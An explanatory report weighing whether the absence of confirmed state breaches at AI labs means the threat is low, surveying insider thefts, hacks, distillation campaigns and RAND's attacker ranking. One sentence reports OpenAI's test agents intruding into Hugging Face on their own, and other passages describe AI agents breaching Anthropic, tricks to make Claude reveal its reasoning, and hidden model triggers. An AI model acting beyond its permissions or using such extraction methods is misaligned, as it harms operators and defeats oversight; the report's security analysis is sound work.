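# Whether the absence of confirmed state breaches at AI labs is evidence of a low state threat

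## What the public record of breaches at AI labs shows

AI labs are the companies, or parts of companies, that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and a few others. Governments regard these models as economically and militarily important, which gives intelligence services a motive to steal them. Yet no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading model. Some observers conclude that the danger from states is overstated, while others answer that successful espionage would look the same from outside. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by "no confirmed breaches", and the public record is less clear-cut than the phrase suggests.

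### What a lab holds that a state might want

The most compact target is the model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's answers. Stored as files, these numbers are the finished model, so anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and can also alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that bad actors can retrain a model whose weights are public to remove its safety protections. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so nobody needs to steal those. Weight theft is a concern for models that a lab sells access to but does not release, and for models it has not yet announced.

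Training methods are harder to picture and perhaps harder to guard. A lab learns which data to use, which techniques work after the first long round of training, and which expensive experiments failed. Some of this knowledge is in documents, and a lot of it is in employees' heads. Source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, includes the software that keeps a data centre full of chips working on a single training run. Labs also have plans covering release dates, dealings with governments, and security arrangements. In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Randy Watt, who heads a firm that assesses threats to companies, also pointed to employees' personal secrets, which an intruder can use for blackmail.

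A state might also prefer to sabotage a rival's model. An attacker who can change a lab's code or training data could plant a hidden flaw.

A thief who wants a model's weights has to move a very large set of files out of a guarded data centre, but a useful training trick can be explained in a sentence. So the lack of any known weight theft is weak evidence about whether methods have been stolen.

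### What exactly is missing

In this report, a breach is unauthorised access to a company's systems or secrets. It is confirmed when the victim or a government publicly acknowledges it. A newspaper story that rests on unnamed employees does not confirm a breach, even if the story is plausible. For a confirmed state breach, the victim or a government must also have publicly named a state as responsible. A state operator is an intelligence service, a military unit, or a contractor or recruit working for one. The state threat is how likely states are to try to steal from or sabotage AI labs, and how able they are to succeed. Likelihood and ability can differ, since a state may try often and fail, or have the skill but use it elsewhere.

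Someone who cites the lack of confirmed breaches may mean that no theft of model weights has been confirmed, that no state intrusion of any kind has been confirmed, or that states are not even trying to break in. The evidence differs for each claim.

The public record supports the claim that no theft of model weights has been confirmed. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. They did note other publicly known security breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. There were break-ins and an arrest at the labs over the next eleven months, but press coverage up to late November 2026 included no confirmed theft of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic each said after a 2026 incident that they knew of no access to their weights, though these are the companies' own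 assurances.

Nobody has confirmed a case in which an intruder or an employee took model weights from an AI lab for a state, but weights have leaked before. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had given to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network within days of the release.

The labs' own reports suggest that states are trying to breach them. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that a suspected China-based group had sent malicious emails to its staff. In a filing with US regulators before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more such applicants (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). That passage doesn't mention states, and people lie on job applications for other reasons, but Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors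 could put pressure on staff after they join. US agencies have also accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another and requires access to the answers but not to the weights (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

A dpa wire report, finanzen.at's *OpenAI* (2026), mentions an AI researcher turned whistleblower who suspected that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. The researcher presented no evidence, so the allegation does not confirm a breach at either lab.

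That leaves the claim about state intrusions of any sort, and here everything depends on the individual cases.

### Intruders from outside

In early 2023, someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, a follow-up to a New York Times story, the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's systems but, it seems, no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. The Times broke the story in July 2024, and OpenAI had still not confirmed it when ITPro wrote. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI technical program manager, objected that a state such as China could have got in just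 as easily.

The only basis for listing this case as non-state is OpenAI's private judgement that the hacker was not a state actor. OpenAI may well have been right, but as the victim it had reason to prefer that conclusion.

There is no such doubt about who infiltrated Microsoft's email. Bengio and colleagues do not say which infiltration they mean, and two fit their description. In May and June 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud. The group used a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and tied the group to the Chinese state. One of the mailboxes belonged to the US Commerce Secretary, whose department controls the export of AI chips. Microsoft learned of the breach from a customer,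 the State Department, which had noticed odd access to its own email. When the board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft and used it to get into the mailboxes of senior executives and of legal and security staff. Microsoft detected the breach on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later. It said the hackers had at first been looking for what Microsoft knew about them, and that it had no evidence they had accessed source code or AI systems. In March it corrected the statement about source code, saying the hackers had used information from the emails to get into some of its code repositories, but it did not change the statement about AI systems.

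Hostile code that analysts attribute to a state has also run inside OpenAI, through a supplier. At the end of March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of Axios, a free software library that programmers worldwide build into their products. Google's threat analysts attributed the operation to a North Korean group. OpenAI disclosed in April that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded and run one of the poisoned versions. The process had access to the certificate that identifies Mac programs as OpenAI's, so the company replaced the certificate. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. The attack hit everyone who downloaded the library during the hours when the poisoned versions were available, so it is poor evidence that North Korea had singled out an AI lab, but it shows that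 a group working for a state can get code to run in a lab's build system without targeting the lab.

Security researchers carried out two other intrusions in 2026. In July, three people from a small firm, Hacktron AI, planted a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI tools and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In October, a start-up called Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims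 it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that source code and weights had stayed out of reach. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral was overstating the implications for national security. Both companies have an interest in how serious the breach appears, and Cathedral, which sells cyber operations to the US government, gains from a frightening story.

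Infobae draws from these cases the picture of a lab as two companies, one that guards the model like a vault and one that runs payroll and sales on the same software as a shoe factory, with every intruder coming in through the second. The picture fits Anthropic's case well. It fits OpenAI's less well, because an internal code repository belongs with the valuables. (A further intrusion of 2026, into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was the doing of OpenAI's own test agents, as Associated Press' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) recounts, and no state had a part in it.)

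In January 2025, security researchers at Wiz Research found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was open to anyone on the internet and gave visitors full control over database operations. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that the database contained more than a million lines of logs with users' chat histories, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. There is no public evidence that anyone got in before Wiz did, but an intelligence service that had found the database first would have had no reason to announce it.

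### Employees

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems, so they can steal weights, poison training data or plant a hidden trigger without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. Its examples include a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code.

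The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains its models. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Silicon UK's *Former Google Chinese Staffer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets* gives those dates and describes the material as the building blocks of Google's supercomputing data centres, meaning infrastructure, hardware and software rather than model weights. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China.

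Ding got the files past Google's leak-detection software by pasting their contents into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Google noticed some of the uploads only in December 2023, seven months after the last one in the indictment. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Ding then told an internal investigator he had only wanted a record of his work, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned, and that Google learned soon afterwards that he had pitched a company to investors in China. Google publicly confirmed the theft and said it had referred the case to law enforcement.

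Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later added economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not to work for an intelligence service. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on counts of both kinds. Judges can still overturn such a verdict after trial or on appeal. The Wall Street Journal's summary, as Mint printed it, was that he gave the material "to China". That goes somewhat further than the original indictment, in which he worked for two start-ups, one of them his own.

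In a second Google case, the U.S. Department of Justice has charged engineers with moving hundreds of files, including trade secrets, to channels bearing the defendants' first names on an outside messaging platform. According to the indictment, copies later ended up on personal devices and on work devices at other companies.

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan is the newest and most ambiguous. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he hid a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone behind the television in a conference room where executives discussed sensitive matters. Someone found it about two days later. Investigators say a camera then placed behind the television recorded his face when he came back to look. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

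He faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, as his lawyer stressed in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). They do prosecute people for spying for foreign governments when they believe they can prove it. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, received 42 months in prison after a jury found in 2022 that he had spied for Saudi Arabia.

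The material pointing to the Saudi state comes from prosecutors. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, lists a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs", searches in an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with the state AI company HUMAIN, and frequent messages with an unnamed representative of the royal family, who allegedly offered Alfozan a place in an AI initiative. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles was ready to guarantee $1 million bail. Prosecutors also say that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for his wife and child, and that after that flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military booked them another, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The defence replies that the member of the military is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of her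 visa. It adds that Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years and was in the process of becoming a citizen. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

A government can post bail for a citizen who doesn't work for it, and a man hoping for a job in Saudi Arabia would have innocent reasons to talk to Saudis about AI. Still, this is more than anyone has put on record against an OpenAI or Anthropic employee before, and prosecutors can add charges later, as they did with Ding. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder in a boardroom would have picked up plans rather than any of these.

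### The cases side by side

| Case | Actor | Taken or reached | Who confirmed it | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Unknown; in OpenAI's view a private individual | Details of the design of its AI systems | Nobody officially when the story broke | Press report, July 2024 | ITPro |
| Microsoft cloud email, May–June 2023 | Storm-0558, tied to the Chinese state | A signing key; mail of 22 customer organisations | Microsoft and the US government | Alarm from a customer, the State Department | Microsoft; Cyber Safety Review Board |
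| Microsoft corporate email, from November 2023 | Russian foreign intelligence | Executives' and security staff's mail; some source code | Microsoft | Microsoft's own security team, January 2024 | Microsoft |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, employee with links to two Chinese start-ups | Over 500 files on AI data centres | Google; a jury in January 2026 | Google's discovery of uploads, December 2023 | ABC News, Silicon UK, Mint |
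| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | No known thief | Chat logs and secret keys, open to anyone | Wiz Research | Researchers' scan | *Position* |
| OpenAI app signing, March 2026 | North Korean group, according to Google | Hostile code in a signing process; no known theft | OpenAI (the incident), Google (the actor) | OpenAI's disclosure, April 2026 | OpenAI; Google |
| OpenAI code repository, July 2026 | Hacktron AI, researchers | Internal code repository | OpenAI, by paying a reward | Researchers' report | Infobae |
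| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Alfozan, employee, according to prosecutors; not guilty plea | Possible recordings of executives | OpenAI and the Justice Department (the device); no court finding | Discovery of the device after about two days | The National, finanzen.at |
| Anthropic business systems, October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Salaries, transcripts, messages, some customer contacts | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's report | TechRadar |

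### How many confirmed state breaches there are

There are no confirmed state breaches of AI labs in the public record if a lab is a company whose main business is frontier models, only outsiders commit breaches, and the victim or a government must have named the state. OpenAI believed its forum hacker was a private individual, researchers were behind some other incidents, and nobody is known to have stolen anything from DeepSeek. The Axios compromise comes closest, but the attribution to a state comes from Google's analysts, and OpenAI reported no loss. Readers who trust that attribution and regard malicious code in a signing process as access would count one breach.

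Counting Microsoft as an AI lab would add two state intrusions to the total. It could reasonably be counted, because it trains its own models and in 2023 also ran OpenAI's models in its data centres, so an intruder who got deep enough into its network might have come near GPT-4's weights. But Microsoft also sells email to many governments, and both intrusions look like ordinary spying on governments and on a company that tracks state hackers. Whether to include them depends on what the count is for. They do little to show that states have gone after AI, but they are strong evidence that state operators can get into a rich and technically able company that builds AI and stay there for weeks.

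Employees also complicate the count. If insiders count and Google is a lab, Ding's theft is a confirmed breach. Whether it is a state breach depends on how one interprets his conviction for economic espionage. The jury found that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but nobody has shown that he was a state operative. Alfozan's case does not add to the count for now, because no court has found that he did what he is accused of and the charge names no state. A superseding indictment could change that and give OpenAI its first confirmed state case.

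So "none", "two" and "four" can all be correct counts, depending on the definition. Under all of these definitions, the number of confirmed weight thefts by a state is zero. Comparisons with other industries need to apply the same definition to both sides. A count that excludes Ding because he was an employee with his own start-up must also exclude the engineers who took chip or aircraft designs to Chinese companies on similar terms, which reduces the number of state thefts recorded in other industries.

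## The case that the missing breaches point to a lower threat

Some people conclude from the lack of confirmed thefts that officials and AI companies have oversold the danger. They argue that states try less hard, or succeed less often, than the alarming accounts suggest, though hardly any claim that states have no interest in AI labs. Policy researchers, security specialists and critics of the AI industry have contributed different parts of the case, and most of them would accept only some of it.

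One reason to expect few thefts is that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that American companies were racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese ones competed for reach with free models that were good enough for many purposes. Beijing also had reason to distrust American models, he said, since a developer can build its own outlook, or even a hidden trigger, into a model. But he said the incentives were mixed and growing, and that many of the American companies had little experience as targets of serious espionage. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same month, warned against assuming that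 Chinese progress rests solely on theft, but also said that US labs are vulnerable to intruders and insiders.

### Too many people would know

Reporters cover OpenAI and Anthropic daily, security firms look for holes in their systems, US agencies track the foreign groups that might attack them, and employees leak and resign in public. In October 2026, news outlets reported on a microphone behind a television at OpenAI and a start-up's access to Anthropic's personnel systems. A state's theft of a leading model would be a far bigger story, so somebody should have reported it by now.

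The argument works best for weights, because of their size. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, assumes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a leading model contains a trillion numbers, a deliberately low figure that makes a file of a few terabytes. He points out that almost nobody needs direct access to that file, even inside the lab. A lab can therefore limit how fast data leaves the data centre and investigate anything unusual. A two-terabyte file would pass through a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. With a limit of one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives defenders much more time to notice.

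Brundage was describing what labs could build, though. Shortly after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he thought the companies' gradual improvements would not be enough to stop the most capable states. He also conceded that a company might be hacked without the public finding out.

Staff can only leak what somebody at the lab has discovered, and leaks can take time. News of the OpenAI forum break-in took fifteen months to get from the staff to a newspaper. The absence of leaks is therefore good evidence against a theft that a lab discovered two years ago, weaker evidence against one it discovered this summer, and very weak evidence against one it never discovered, which only the thief's side or a foreign intelligence service could reveal. The law adds limited pressure to disclose. Lohn found only generic demands for incident reporting in the California and New York statutes, and he suggested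 that the federal cybersecurity agency might order model providers to report breaches.

A similar, smaller inference from an absence of accusations has already proved a poor guide to what came next. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* observed that Anthropic had not caught China's big technology companies distilling its models, "or they would have been called out publicly already". Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the biggest, of the largest distillation campaign it has measured. The observation may have been right at the time, and its author allowed that the big companies might be distilling the models anyway.

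### A stolen model would leave traces

Someone who steals a model presumably wants to use it, and its answers can then reveal the theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the files of a model called Miqu online. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French lab, and within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Researchers have since proposed more systematic tests, such as checking whether two models give the same wrong answers about obscure facts. Nobody has publicly shown in these ways that a Chinese model was copied from OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights.

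The pace of Chinese progress also fits a lower threat. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. If China's developers had the leaders' files, one might expect that gap to close suddenly. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that American threats of sanctions over intellectual property theft underplay Chinese innovation. To the extent that innovation explains China's progress, there is less reason to infer theft.

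But resemblance between models is unreliable evidence of copying. In November 2023 a Hugging Face user asked for two components of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, to be renamed so that it would work with software written for Meta's Llama 2. The similarity later contributed to a story that Chinese companies were simply relying on American work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that all large language models have extremely similar designs and differ mainly in their training data. Distillation can also make models resemble each other. A model trained on millions of Claude's answers will pick up some of Claude's habits, so an outsider who finds those habits cannot easily tell whether the developer copied the weights or only the answers.

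A thief may also not want to release what it stole. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. An intelligence service would more likely use the model for hacking or analysis on its own machines, where outsiders cannot query it. The lack of traces is therefore evidence against the theory that a Chinese company is selling a stolen American model under its own name, but much weaker evidence against private use by a state.

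### What the distillation campaigns imply

The best evidence for a lower estimate of the threat comes from the labs' complaints. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

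Extracting Claude's reasoning took a lot of work. Operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and they saved the results to train Alibaba's models. At the peak, they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they moved to another. One lab that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning.

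Anyone who already had the weights and the machines to run them could skip all of this, because they could read the model's reasoning in full and nobody could cut off their access. The trouble these companies took to get answers from Anthropic therefore suggests that they had no usable copy. Distillation alone doesn't show this, since labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

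Moonshot's conduct is even harder to explain if the Chinese state has a copy of Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, was analysing footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another exposed working passwords for the systems of major Chinese companies. All of this went to an American company. Chinese officials may not have known, but if they could have given Moonshot a copy of Claude, they would have had a strong reason to do so.

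So Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek very probably had no usable copy of the Claude models they were distilling in the middle of 2026. This is some evidence of a lower threat, because they are among the companies that would gain most from a theft. Distillation may also reduce the demand for theft, since a company that can buy much of what it wants through fake accounts has less reason to risk a break-in. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation gets round the defences US companies have built to protect their weights.

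The usual reply is that companies and intelligence services are different actors. A service that had stolen Claude's weights would hesitate to share them with half a dozen competing companies, because each extra person who knew would make discovery more likely, and the service would lose its access if the theft were discovered. The files might not help the companies much either. Weights come without the software that serves a model to thousands of users at once, and handling 3 million requests a day with a very large model takes many advanced chips, which US export controls make scarce in China. Distillation through fake accounts uses Anthropic's chips instead. A stolen copy also becomes outdated quickly. Alibaba was collecting answers from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and by June Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already targeting Opus 4.8.

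That reply would be more convincing if only companies used Claude this way, but state operators seem to use it too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a well-known security researcher called The Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic at all if China was doing so well in AI. The same question applies to theft, because a hacking group with its own copy of Claude would seem to have little reason to run its operations on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could watch.

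Anthropic's September report gives a second example, in which a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard used Claude at every stage of a campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers who got into its executives' email. If the attribution is right, even these hackers were using Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a user whom Anthropic linked to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user had Claude write about 16 software modules for suppressing air defences, with a default scenario that at one point listed 12 targets in Taiwan.

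These users may have found Claude convenient, and a secret service does not tell every hacker and military researcher what it has. Even so, the "different actors" reply now holds only if the stolen weights were kept from the state's own hackers and weapons researchers as well as its companies. That is possible, but the theft would be less useful to the state if so few people could use the weights.

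A more serious gap in the inference is that distillation campaigns provide evidence about models anyone can pay to use, but almost none about restricted or unannounced models, which a state may want more. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Lohn named Mythos as the kind of model that gives a state a new reason to steal, because it is unusually good at finding software flaws and China, which cannot buy access, would have to steal the model to learn what it can do.

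### The record of inflated threats

Warnings about hidden computer threats have been wrong before. In 2009 the American television programme *60 Minutes* blamed hackers for a large blackout in Brazil two years earlier, which Brazilian investigators had traced to soot on the power lines' insulators. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared Washington's warnings of cyber catastrophe to the run-up to the Iraq war. They wrote that officials asserted a grave danger but kept the evidence classified, the press repeated the claim, and contractors stood to profit from the response. They argued that Congress should have verifiable evidence before acting.

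This criticism mainly concerned predictions of collapsing power grids and wars fought by computer, and it applies only partly to espionage. Thomas Rid, one of the best-known sceptics, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that the incidents people called cyber war were really sabotage, espionage and subversion. He thought the talk of war was exaggerated but did not doubt that the spying was real.

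AI companies have their own reasons to talk up foreign threats. After Anthropic's report on the Chinese hacking group, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told readers they were "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would eliminate freely available models. Meta released such models, so LeCun had a stake too. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which presents itself in its threat reports as a defender against China while it lobbies Washington.

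A sceptic who dismisses Anthropic's reports as lobbying loses the best evidence that Chinese companies lack the weights, which is their reported use of distillation. The figure of 151 million exchanges and the judgement that Alibaba was responsible both come from Anthropic. The Chinese government rejects the US accusations and calls distillation common practice in the industry. It is sensible to discount both the lobbying argument and the distillation argument a little. Anthropic can count traffic on its own servers fairly reliably, but its judgements about which government is behind an account need more support.

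The claim that foreign spies are certainly inside the labs has drawn similar criticism. The whistleblower Jacob Coxon said he was 90 percent sure that there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* and Antena 3, which both relay a South China Morning Post report, say that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim really irresponsible on social media. Both outlets also cite a count that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, so an accusation without evidence casts suspicion on many people. That is a good reason not to make such a claim lightly, but it does not show that the claim is false.

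Iraq is the best-known case of missing evidence being read as concealment. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis showed how the analysts had protected their belief from disproof. They counted any signs of weapons as support for it, and because they knew Iraq had deceived inspectors before, they took a lack of signs as evidence that Iraq was hiding things well. It is the same mistake to treat the lack of confirmed breaches at AI labs as proof of how good the spies are.

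Jervis still thought the analysts' inference was more plausible than the alternatives open to them at the time, since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors. Jervis faulted them for being far too certain and for not noticing how much of their case rested on assumptions about Saddam. They also had reason to distrust a lack of evidence, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had believed.

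## The case that the missing breaches tell us little

People who give little weight to the absence of confirmed breaches at AI labs expect a capable intelligence service to hide a theft at least as well as Iraq hid its nuclear programme before 1991. They think the public would probably have heard nothing whether or not a theft had happened, and they can argue this without claiming that one has.

The main argument for this view is that the known cases are a biased sample. A state intrusion becomes public only if someone notices it, identifies who was behind it and decides to disclose it. A careless intruder sets off alarms and leaves traces of its origin, while a careful one may do neither and never be counted. The known cases are therefore mostly intrusions that went wrong for the intruder, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

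Public cases show how much detection can depend on luck. Microsoft learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion because a customer noticed something odd. The researchers who got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2026 reported their intrusions, which a spy would not do.

Selection also affects the lessons that experts draw from known cases. Lohn testified that most major past intrusions came from poor basic security, such as default passwords. If crude intrusions are easier to discover, they will dominate any list of known ones, whatever the most skilled operators are doing. The pattern Lohn described therefore may not mean that a lab with good basic security is safe.

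Whoever detects a breach may keep quiet about it. A company may fear losing customers or hurting its share price. A government that discovers a theft by reading the thief's messages has a stronger reason for silence, since after an announcement the thief would realize its messages were being read and change its codes.

The selection argument is limited because even skilled services get caught. The Russian hackers who guessed a password to get into Microsoft's corporate email are among the best in the world, and Microsoft found them within two months. A service has no reason to use its rarest tools where simple ones will do, and simple tools are easier to spot. So the argument is strongest for the few operations where a state uses its best people and methods, and weaker for its everyday work.

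### RAND's ranking of attackers

The best-known attempt to separate those kinds of operation comes from an American research institute. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attacks into five levels by the people, time and money behind them. A follow-up from the same institute, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the ranking:

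| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Who works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders, who have less money but more access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
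| 4 | 100 specialists for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations |

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from ordinary hacking to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each level of attacker. Eight were probably not feasible for the three lower levels but feasible for a state. The study also described the defences needed against each level. It judged that no lab could yet achieve those needed against level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

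The feasibility scores are easy to overinterpret. They apply to attacks on an average technology company with ordinary protections, and an attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the defences for level 3 would stop anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a level 5 operation.

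Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how common and how feasible advanced attacks are.

This is the most direct support for the selection argument from people in a position to know, but it is hearsay. The study does not specify the number of attacks, the period, or whose attacks the experts had in mind, and outsiders cannot check the claim. American officials may know their own government's operations best, and those are deliberately kept secret. The statement also covers targets of every kind, so it supports a general belief that state operations seldom become public, but does not show that any of them hit an AI lab.

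RAND added that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. It cites an earlier RAND study, but that study measured how long software flaws stay unknown, not how long intruders stay in a network.

US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report cited by RAND. The public learned this two years later, and only because Edward Snowden had leaked a secret budget. Outsiders still don't know what most of those operations were. An estimate of American activity in 2011 based on confirmed cases would have been far too low.

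The study also gives some support to the opposing view. According to RAND, even the most advanced states seldom mount level 5 operations, while the leading ones can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If AI labs have been ordinary targets, they have probably faced the kind of attack that sometimes gets caught. The absence of confirmed breaches is least informative if a state has made a lab one of its few highest priorities, and we can't determine from that absence whether a state has done so.

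### What experts have said about the labs' defences since

RAND made its judgement on the highest level of protection in 2024, and the labs have since hired security staff from US intelligence agencies. Drawing on a May 2025 workshop of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already have the measures for the two lowest levels. They thought labs could probably start on the third level at once. The two highest levels would change a lab's daily work, and parts of them might need government help.

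RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about one narrow case, heavily protected facilities that developers could build today with proven technology to run finished models. The facilities would have limited connections and fixed software, so the report recommends them for national security work, emergency response and trials. A lab that serves a model to millions of people over the internet would still need a different solution.

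The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how far labs' security is from stopping a state. Hacktron AI reached the internal code in under three days and for less than $3,000, which puts the break-in near the bottom of RAND's ranking by time and money. A standard state operation can spend more than 3,000 times as much. Labs presumably guard their model weights better than their code. But RAND's ranking also predates AI agents that can do much of a hacker's work, so a small budget now buys more than it did then.

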